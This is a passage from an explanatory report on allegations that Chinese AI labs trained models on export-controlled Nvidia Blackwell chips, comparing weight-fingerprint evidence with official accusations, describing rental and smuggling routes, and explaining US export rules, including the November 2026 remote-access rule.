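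At this price, "more than half a billion" dollars requires at least 7,150 chips. The low end of the best estimates comes to $462 million, so even if those estimates are right, the claim is likely but not certain. The outer ranges run from $182 million to $1.9 billion.

These are the costs of buying the clusters, and a lab that rented one for a few months would have paid far less. In testimony for the House science committee, policy researcher Gregory C. Allen priced DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each, or about $5.6 million. Blackwell chips cost more to rent, but even at $5 an hour, the 3.1 million GPU-hours calculated for V4-Pro would cost about $15 million, compared with $140 million to $175 million to buy the cluster.

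DePue adds that the four labs' total spending on export-controlled GPUs is likely in the billions of dollars. At his price, $2 billion would buy about 28,600 chips, at least three times his best estimates for the five runs. That is possible, since the companies also need chips for research and serving customers, but the published weights provide no evidence of chips used for those purposes or of whether the labs bought any of them.

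## What US officials, the labs and Nvidia have said

US officials and unnamed sources accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips well before DePue published his finding. They also made claims about locations, suppliers and smuggling, but most of the accusers were anonymous.

### DeepSeek

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The chips were reportedly first installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After the chips passed inspection by server equipment developers, the installations were dismantled and the chips were shipped to China. The Information put the number of chips in the thousands, according to China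 Money Network.

Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the idea "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia's reply concerned only smuggling, so it does not rule out DeepSeek using Blackwell chips in a foreign data center. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the matter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been pressing the US government to allow more sales to China.

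The second allegation came in February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, China, and that the US expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official wouldn't say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

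Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the US Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied with a general objection to US export controls.

Reuters stated the claim more firmly when it repeated it. It first reported that the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia and that their use "could represent" a violation of the controls. In a later story, which Virginia Business carried, it reported that DeepSeek had used a cluster in mainland China in an apparent violation, citing the same official and adding no new evidence.

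The accounts cited here don't name the model. V4 is the obvious candidate, although Reuters expected the model within about a week and DeepSeek didn't release V4 until April. If DeepSeek had finished pre-training V4-Pro when the official spoke, a run of two to three months must have begun by about the end of December 2025. That fits The Information's report that DeepSeek was already using the chips that month.

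### Moonshot AI

On 22 July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of acquiring servers containing GB300 chips. He wrote that it had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

Kratsios said here that Moonshot acquired servers, in a place he didn't name, and separately that it used chips in Thailand, which it could have done without owning them. He said only that training was the likely purpose, and he didn't mention K3 in this sentence.

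Other accounts are more specific. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government said Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, reports that Kratsios said Moonshot trained K3 at a data center in Thailand. Both are reasonable readings of the post, but "acquired" doesn't have to mean "bought", and the quoted sentence doesn't establish which model Moonshot trained in Thailand.

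OODA Loop also relays a claim from three people familiar with the matter that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips "including" Blackwell. Their claim is about training, which DePue's method can't test directly. The word "including" means that Moonshot may have used some older chips too. Two of the three said Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips for future models such as K4.

Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese embassy responded when Reuters asked about Kratsios's post. Nvidia had not answered by the next day, according to iFeng's *Kimi K3太强惹麻烦！美国指控月之暗面违规用GB300芯片训练* (2026). Nvidia had earlier denied that a loophole allowed exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and said it had always followed the rules.

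Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training K3 on the outputs of Fable, a model from the US company Anthropic. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). It doesn't appear to have denied the chip claim. Its silence is only weak evidence that the claim is true, because Moonshot had good reasons to avoid the subject. It was planning to list its shares in Hong Kong, and an admission could have caused trouble in both China and the US, since Tom's Hardware accused it in a headline of getting around Chinese import controls as well as US export controls.

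The US government was still investigating when Kratsios made his accusation. The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed a formal inquiry into whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting advanced US chips. An administration official said there were preliminary talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to US technology. BIS doesn't appear to have published any findings since.

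#### The Qingyang servers

The most detailed allegation against Moonshot appeared on 10 November, two days before DePue's report. It concerns the contract for 32 B300 servers that Bloomberg found in financing documents. According to Stan, the servers are in Qingyang, a city in western China with a national computing hub. Moonshot supposedly agreed in August to rent them for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350 percent more than the usual US price.

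Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that presents itself online as a seller of DJI drones, owns the servers. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show where that company got them. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank for the purchase and put up the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. If that is true, the bank lent money against a contract that misidentified the customer. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name was removed from the records, which could have been done to correct an error or to hide a real customer. Nvidia said the firms involved weren't its customers and didn't get its support. Super Micro, which made the servers, said it didn't do business with them either.

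Even if the documents are accurate, these servers can't account for K3, because Moonshot would have signed the contract a month after releasing the model. They can't account for K3.1-Pro's starting values either, since the model's fingerprint doesn't match the B300.

### How the allegations compare with the readings

DePue's readings support the allegations about the type of chip, but can't test those about location or how the labs got access.

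| Allegation | Source | What DePue's readings add |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwell for its next model | The Information, Dec 2025; US official, Feb 2026 | Support: both V4 models match Blackwell |
| Smugglers took the chips from foreign data centers to China | The Information, Dec 2025 | Nothing |
| DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia | US official, Feb 2026 | Nothing |
| DeepSeek would remove signs of US chips | US official, Feb 2026 | Some evidence against: V4's weights still had a trace |
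| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers | Kratsios, Jul 2026 | Support for use of a GB200 or GB300, but not for ownership |
| Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand | Kratsios, Jul 2026 | The same support for the chip, nothing on Thailand |
| Moonshot trained K3 partly or wholly on Blackwell | Three unnamed people, relayed by OODA Loop | Support for Blackwell at the start of the run |
| Moonshot rented B300 servers in Qingyang | Documents seen by Bloomberg, Nov 2026 | No support from K3 or K3.1-Pro, which match a different chip |

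The agreement on K3 is more impressive than the agreement on DeepSeek because Kratsios named a specific chip, the GB300. It is one of the two chips that match K3's thread count, and a count matching Hopper or the B300 would have been evidence against his claim. The claims about DeepSeek mentioned only Blackwell, so a match with any of the four Blackwell data-center chips would have fitted them.

The earlier accounts did not mention the two types of Blackwell system that DePue found behind the V4 models. His finding is compatible with smuggling, but V4-Pro fits that explanation slightly less well because Nvidia mostly sells the GB200 and GB300 in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs. These would be harder to move discreetly than the eight-GPU servers that usually hold B200s and B300s. A smuggler could still take a rack apart, so this isn't strong evidence for a foreign data center.

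The official's prediction that DeepSeek would hide its use of American chips was at best partly right. DeepSeek didn't name the training chips in its V4 paper, but it published V4-Flash with hundreds of unused rows still holding their original random values. Overwriting those rows would have been easy and probably wouldn't have affected the model's answers. DeepSeek may not have known that someone could identify a chip from them, or it may not have been trying to hide anything.

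### Whether the two kinds of evidence are independent

The officials couldn't have based their claims on the published weights. The unnamed official spoke to Reuters about two months before DeepSeek released V4. Kratsios posted his accusation on 22 July, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July. The government must have had another source, unless it had obtained the weights early.

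DePue knew of the allegations when he published. That could have influenced which models he examined or how he described the results, but it is very unlikely to have produced the thread counts. A wrong count wouldn't match the weights even if he expected Blackwell, and he read recent models from five other Chinese labs as Hopper.

The allegations are less clearly independent of each other, so they may not count as separate pieces of evidence. The Information's sources, the official who spoke to Reuters and Kratsios may all have relied on the same intelligence. The three people who described K3's training may have known about it first-hand or may have been repeating what officials told them.

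Combining the two kinds of evidence can also mean counting Kratsios's claim twice. DePue couldn't completely rule out AMD hardware for K3, and Kratsios's claim is a good reason to think the chips were Nvidia's. But if someone uses that claim to dismiss AMD, the Blackwell reading is no longer fully independent confirmation of it. This problem doesn't arise with V4-Flash, because DePue excluded AMD by testing the weights.

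Together, the accusers' accounts and DePue's data make a fairly strong case that Moonshot and DeepSeek trained these models on Blackwell, because the officials and unnamed sources described training and outsiders can check the data. The claims about Thailand, Inner Mongolia and smuggling still depend entirely on the original accusers' accounts.

### MiniMax and Ant Group

There appears to be no earlier public allegation that MiniMax or Ant Group used Blackwell chips, so the readings for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash are the most novel part of Unemployment Labs' findings.

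If purchase records or former employees later showed that either company had used these chips, that would be a good test of DePue's method, because he would have identified the hardware before anyone else publicly suggested it.

### Responses since 12 November

Neither Nvidia nor any of the four Chinese companies appears to have replied publicly to DePue's report by early December. It isn't clear that journalists asked all of them, so their silence doesn't amount to a refusal to comment. A company that disagreed could point to an error in the analysis or publish its training logs, but it would gain little by drawing attention to a report that most of its customers may never have heard of.

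The US government doesn't appear to have commented on the report. The Commerce Department announced its new rule on remote access four days after DePue published, but there is no evidence that his report prompted it. Stan reported on 10 November that Washington was already mapping how Chinese companies rented chips they couldn't buy.

Beijing's statements that month were about other cases. On 12 November a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a Chinese university's reported purchase of H200s. Mao said she wasn't aware of the case and repeated China's opposition to US chip controls, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The Chinese news site TMTPost reported that she gave a similar answer the next day when Bloomberg asked about Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center.

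Chinese officials reacted much more strongly to the new US rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, calling it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (an attempt to apply US law abroad) on 17 November. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). As reported, neither ministry's statement addressed whether the four labs had used Blackwell chips.

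Moonshot's reported business dealings are more informative than these statements. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), published on 6 November, described an attempt to get remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. Within days of the new US rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If that account is right, Moonshot was arranging to use Blackwell chips abroad when DePue published, but the canceled deal can't explain the chips used for K3.

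## Ways Chinese labs can reach Blackwell chips

A Chinese lab can rent Blackwell chips from a foreign cloud company, become the main tenant of a data center built for it abroad, own chips through a company in another country, or buy smuggled ones inside China. In the first three arrangements, the chips stay outside China. A foreign company owns them in the first two, and a Chinese group owns them in the third.

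### Renting from a foreign cloud

A cloud company buys the chips, installs them in a data center and sells time on them. The customer sends its code and training text over a network and downloads the finished weights, so it never has to handle the hardware.

ByteDance's rental in Norway is the best-documented example. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) draws on company filings to describe how Spring (SG), a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, rented the chips from Nscale, a British cloud company. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for a US stock listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

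Filings are better evidence than anonymous sources because a company can face penalties for misstatements in them. The deal also involves 2,000 chips, which is more than DePue's best estimate of the number used for the whole DeepSeek-V4-Flash run.

Nscale's other Chinese business is less certain. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from 1 December, based on unnamed sources, that Tencent will use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. The report describes future use, so it doesn't conflict with DePue's Hopper reading for Tencent's newest readable model.

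Some Chinese companies have carried their data abroad by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from one Chinese company flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to Fortune (2025). The company had earlier rented servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* adds that the Malaysian operator later asked the company to register a local business to avoid scrutiny. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story. Neither article mentions Blackwell chips.

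### Data centers built abroad for a Chinese tenant

A very large customer can agree to rent most of a data center's capacity before the chips arrive, which helps the operator raise the money to buy them. The operator still owns the hardware.

In the largest reported case, ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster* reports that Aolani would own and operate the systems, and that Nvidia had no objection as long as the cluster complied with US rules.

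The chips are probably GB200s, although most coverage calls them B200s, which have 148 SMs. Tom's Hardware describes the systems as GB200 racks with 72 GPUs each, and 500 of those racks hold exactly 36,000 GPUs. If so, a model started on this cluster would have the 152-SM fingerprint.

The 36,000 figure was a plan. The Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, and TechNode Global noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story. Aolani said at the time that it was operating with about $100 million of hardware. At DePue's price, that amount would buy only about 1,400 GPUs.

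Aolani's later announcements make a project of that size more plausible. In September 2026, Aolani (2026) said that 22,000 more GPUs in early 2027 would bring its total to over 48,000, so it must have had about 26,000 installed or on the way. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) puts the company's commitments in Malaysia for 2026 at about 80 megawatts, enough for about 40,000 GPUs at roughly 2 kilowatts each. Neither announcement names ByteDance, so the claim about ByteDance's share still depends on the Journal's sources.

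The Malaysian government may not be able to settle the matter. Johari Abdul Ghani, a minister, said on 1 December that the authorities lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

### Owning chips through a foreign company

A Chinese group can set up or buy a company in a country such as Singapore, have it import the chips, and keep them in a data center outside China. The sales records then list the local company as the buyer. The group has more control over the chips than if it rented them, and it doesn't have to compete with other customers for them.

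This route has the least public evidence of the four. Chinese groups do run data centers abroad. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business has opened its sixth in Malaysia. But the article says Alibaba is turning to substitutes for foreign AI chips, and it doesn't report any Blackwell chips at these sites.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is the closest thing to a case involving Blackwell chips. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners form a network that "may have ties" to China. That falls well short of showing that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed, and C4ADS doesn't connect it to any of DePue's four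 labs.

The more serious allegation is that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. By Epoch AI's count, about 80 percent of the missing 50,000 were B200s. The missing chips could also have been in storage, at sites Nvidia didn't check, or with buyers elsewhere in the region. Epoch AI's model allows that none reached China.

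Questions about Megaspeed also played a part in the November crisis at Nvidia, when Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive and later got it back. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they believed his exit was directly tied to chip smuggling, but Nvidia's board had also been investigating his personal conduct.

### Smuggling chips into China

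A smuggler typically has a company in an unrestricted country order the servers, then ships them to China under a false description. Brokers there find the final buyers. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so journalists can see some of the trade.

The best-documented Blackwell hardware in China is a single GB300 rack in Shanghai. Stan (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of it in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack as security for a bank loan, and the loan documents included its serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Another company's documents described a GB200 server at the same site, which has links to Megaspeed's founder.

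Gigabyte then said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). The serial number and Gigabyte's reply make this case much stronger than an anonymous allegation, though nobody has confirmed how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. The rack has only 72 GPUs, about 3 percent of the number DePue estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

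The evidence for smuggling on a scale large enough for training comes mainly from a US criminal case against people at the server maker Super Micro. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, the defendants steered $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that the scheme included B200s. Indictments usually rest on documents, but the court hasn't yet tested these claims.

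Malaysian customs officers found 72 server units falsely labeled "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted another shipment there, labeled as electric components, as Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) notes that officials didn't name the October shipment's chipmaker, buyer or destination, so it isn't clear evidence of smuggling to China.

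Other documented cases involve far fewer chips than a training cluster. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records, so the true totals are almost certainly higher.

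#### Jensen Huang's Senate testimony

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. A year earlier, Nvidia had called the report of smuggled chips at DeepSeek far-fetched.

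The admission hurts Nvidia, so it is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't confirm the allegation against DeepSeek. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) treats how the chips reached China, and how many did, as open questions even after the hearing.

Huang (2026) says in his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting" them to China. This doesn't rule out sales to customers that Nvidia wrongly trusted. Huang adds that he didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia is still investigating.

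### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would be about a third of China's total computing power. It combines two calculations that should give similar answers, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer:

- Diversion: Epoch AI adds up publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduces the figure for allegations that may be false and increases it for smuggling nobody detected. The median result is about 530,000.

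- Resale: It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median result is about 700,000.

The diversion figure depends heavily on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. It also depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's median is 25 percent, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent reasonable, which is the main reason its final range is so wide.

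The resale calculation takes much of its method from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Because the methods overlap, the similarity between the two estimates for that year is only modest support for either.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 smuggled physical chips, about half of them Blackwell. That implies roughly 140,000 Blackwell chips, at least 15 times the combined total of DePue's best estimates for the five training runs. Even if the true number were a fifth of that, smuggling could have supplied all five runs.

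#### Evidence from trade statistics

Epoch AI also compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia across 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. False labels could produce this gap, since smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but may declare the goods accurately in China. Countries also record trade differently for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

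The chip research firm SemiAnalysis makes a similar argument with larger numbers. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of the difference is because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia would count as Taiwanese in China's figures but as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

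That explains how goods can travel through a third country, but it doesn't show that they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues concede that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But they argue that the units coming through Malaysia and Indonesia, at an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, are far too expensive to be ordinary servers. The 30 AI servers seized in Malaysia in October were worth about $400,000 each, which supports their argument.

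The price is good evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips, but not of which chips they contain. A server with eight H200s can cost a similar amount, and the US has allowed some H200 sales to China. SemiAnalysis's estimate of at least $11 billion for this trade in 2026 could therefore include some legal exports as well as ordinary servers.

Patel and colleagues take their 1.5-gigawatt estimate of restricted chips in China from SemiAnalysis's own model of where every AI chip goes. The firm sells the model to subscribers, so most outsiders can't check the inputs. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 750,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 through the end of 2025, so the two estimates are compatible if smuggling continued at a similar pace in 2026.

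Since none of these figures covers chips used abroad, they can't show whether smuggling is more common than renting.

### What the fingerprints indicate about the route

The fingerprints don't show which of the four routes a lab used, because a B200 fills a matrix the same way wherever it is and whoever owns it.

The only possible clue is the difference between 148 and 152 SMs, which would help if one type of chip were available only abroad or only in China. The cases above suggest otherwise:

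| Case | Location | Chip | SMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Nscale | Norway | B200 | 148 |
| ByteDance and Aolani | Malaysia | Probably GB200 | 152 |
| Tencent and Nscale | Indonesia | GB300 | 152 |
| Super Micro indictment | China, allegedly | Partly B200 | 148 |
| Shanghai Shuoyao | Shanghai | GB300 | 152 |

Both types are found inside and outside China. The Shanghai rack also weakens the idea that GB200s and GB300s are too awkward to smuggle, although one rack is much easier to move than the roughly 30 racks that DePue's estimate for V4-Pro would require.

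The number of chips doesn't identify the route either, because rented clusters and smuggled shipments can both be large enough for the five runs. A lab may also have used more than one route. Outlook India suggests in its summary that overseas data centers may explain the finding. That is possible, but confirming it would require evidence from outside the weights, such as a rental contract, a shipping record or a serial number.

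## When using Blackwell breaks US export rules

Whether a Chinese company broke US law by training a model on Blackwell chips depends on where the chips were, who owned them and when the company used them. For years, US rules have required a licence to send such chips to China or to a Chinese company abroad. Until 19 November 2026, the rules mostly let Chinese companies rent the same chips over a network. All six models in DePue's finding came out before that date, so the older rules apply.

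### What needed a licence when the models were made

BIS, the US export-control bureau, regulates three kinds of event under its Export Administration Regulations:

- Export: sending a chip from the United States to another country.
- Re-export: sending it from one foreign country to another.
- In-country transfer: changing who uses the chip, or what they use it for, within one foreign country.

Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but US export rules still cover them because the US claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

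Sending Blackwell chips to China requires a licence. Since 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has also required one for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, even if the chips are going to a third country. A seller therefore needed a licence to ship B200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to an ordinary Malaysian company.

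The second requirement became harder to follow in January 2025, when the Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that system, and some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS answered that the requirement had applied all along, because the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule never covered chips for companies headquartered in China.

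A BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) described this as a clarification of rules in place since 2023, but others saw a gap in the rules. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether the gap ever existed. The 18-month figure seems too long, since only about 12 months passed between the two announcements.

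The confusion matters for most of DePue's models. If training took about as long as he assumes, the labs started training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3 before BIS issued the guidance. An exporter that had sold chips to a subsidiary of one of those labs could argue that it misunderstood the rule.

### Remote access before the new rule

BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity wasn't subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centers could therefore offer remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same hardware would have required a licence.

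In a May 2025 policy statement on AI training, BIS warned that a chip exporter could need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It gave a similar warning to Americans who supported such training. Ordinary commercial training didn't meet that test.

BIS could also restrict remote access through the conditions on an individual licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to send certain chips, including the H200, to China, and required the recipients to screen their customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the screening was meant to stop unauthorized users, such as foreign militaries, from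 accessing the chips remotely.

Stephen Wu remarked that US controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it. This was therefore a fair description of most cloud rental when the six models were made, but it leaves out the 2023 requirement, under which the buyer's nationality could matter more than the destination.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released the text of the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments and considers changes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, gives 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline.

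The main change is that anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As with the 2023 requirement, a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Under BIS's regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask who the customer is.

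#### How much computing power is significant

The limit is a total processing performance, or TPP, of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit arithmetic,

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

GB200: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000

A data center therefore reaches the limit with about 333 B200s or 300 GB200s. The lowest of DePue's best estimates is 500 GPUs, for MiniMax-M3, so all five training runs would probably have been over the limit. The low ends of his ranges for MiniMax-M3 (200 GPUs) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (250 GPUs) would be under it if the chips were B200s.

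A lab could still train a large model within the limit, but slowly. The 3.1 million GPU-hours calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 300 GB200s about 14 months. Splitting the run across several sites might not help, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a single system.

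#### Existing data centers and other changes

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts providing more than the limit to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. Data centers already doing so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which suggests BIS's main threat is to cut off their supply of new chips.

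BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. The exemption could matter to ByteDance, but a general language model like Kimi K3 doesn't appear to qualify.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

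BIS requires a licence to ship a chip or change its use when the purpose is to give a Chinese company large-scale access. It has not declared that cloud computing is itself an export. Wiley's lawyers therefore describe the old position on cloud services as narrowed but not entirely overturned.

#### Why the rule came when it did

*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) described the plan to restrict remote access on 31 August, more than ten weeks before DePue published his report. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, and that its purpose is to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing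 controls.

### Four ways to get the same fingerprint

Suppose a Chinese lab trains four identical models on 2,000 GB200s, getting the chips a different way each time. All four models would have the same fingerprint, but the lab's legal position would differ depending on how it got the chips.

| Where the lab got the chips | Licence needed before 19 November? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
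| Smuggled into China | Yes | Yes |
| Owned by the lab's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, according to BIS | Yes |
| Rented from a Malaysian-owned cloud | Usually not | Yes |
| Rented in the United States | Usually not | Usually not |

BIS can fine an exporter who didn't have a required licence, even for an honest mistake. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation. Other people can be liable under General Prohibition Ten, which forbids buying, storing, using or servicing a chip while knowing that someone exported it illegally. This provision is the most direct way that using a chip, rather than shipping one, can break the rules.

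#### Chips smuggled into China

The people who sent the chips to China without a licence would be liable, as would anyone who knowingly helped. The lab would be liable if it knew about the illegal export when it bought or used the chips. If it rented them from a data center inside China, it might plausibly claim not to have known where they came from.

An investigator would have to trace the chips into China and show that nobody had a licence to send them. A serial number like the Shanghai rack's could establish the route. Showing that there was no licence requires government records, because BIS generally keeps individual licences confidential. The lack of any reported licence for Blackwell chips therefore doesn't quite prove that none exist.

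Before 19 November, a manufacturer that sold the chips to an apparently genuine Malaysian buyer would usually have been liable only if it knew they were going on to China. Now the shipment to Malaysia also needs a licence, so investigators may be able to prove a violation without tracing the chips to China.

#### Chips owned by a subsidiary in Malaysia

The exporter would be liable first, because it needed a licence to sell to a company with a Chinese parent. The lab and its subsidiary could also be liable if they knew the exporter didn't have one. Liability would depend mainly on who ultimately owned the buyer, when the chips arrived and whether there was a licence. Ownership could be hard to establish if the buyer was a new company with several layers of shareholders.

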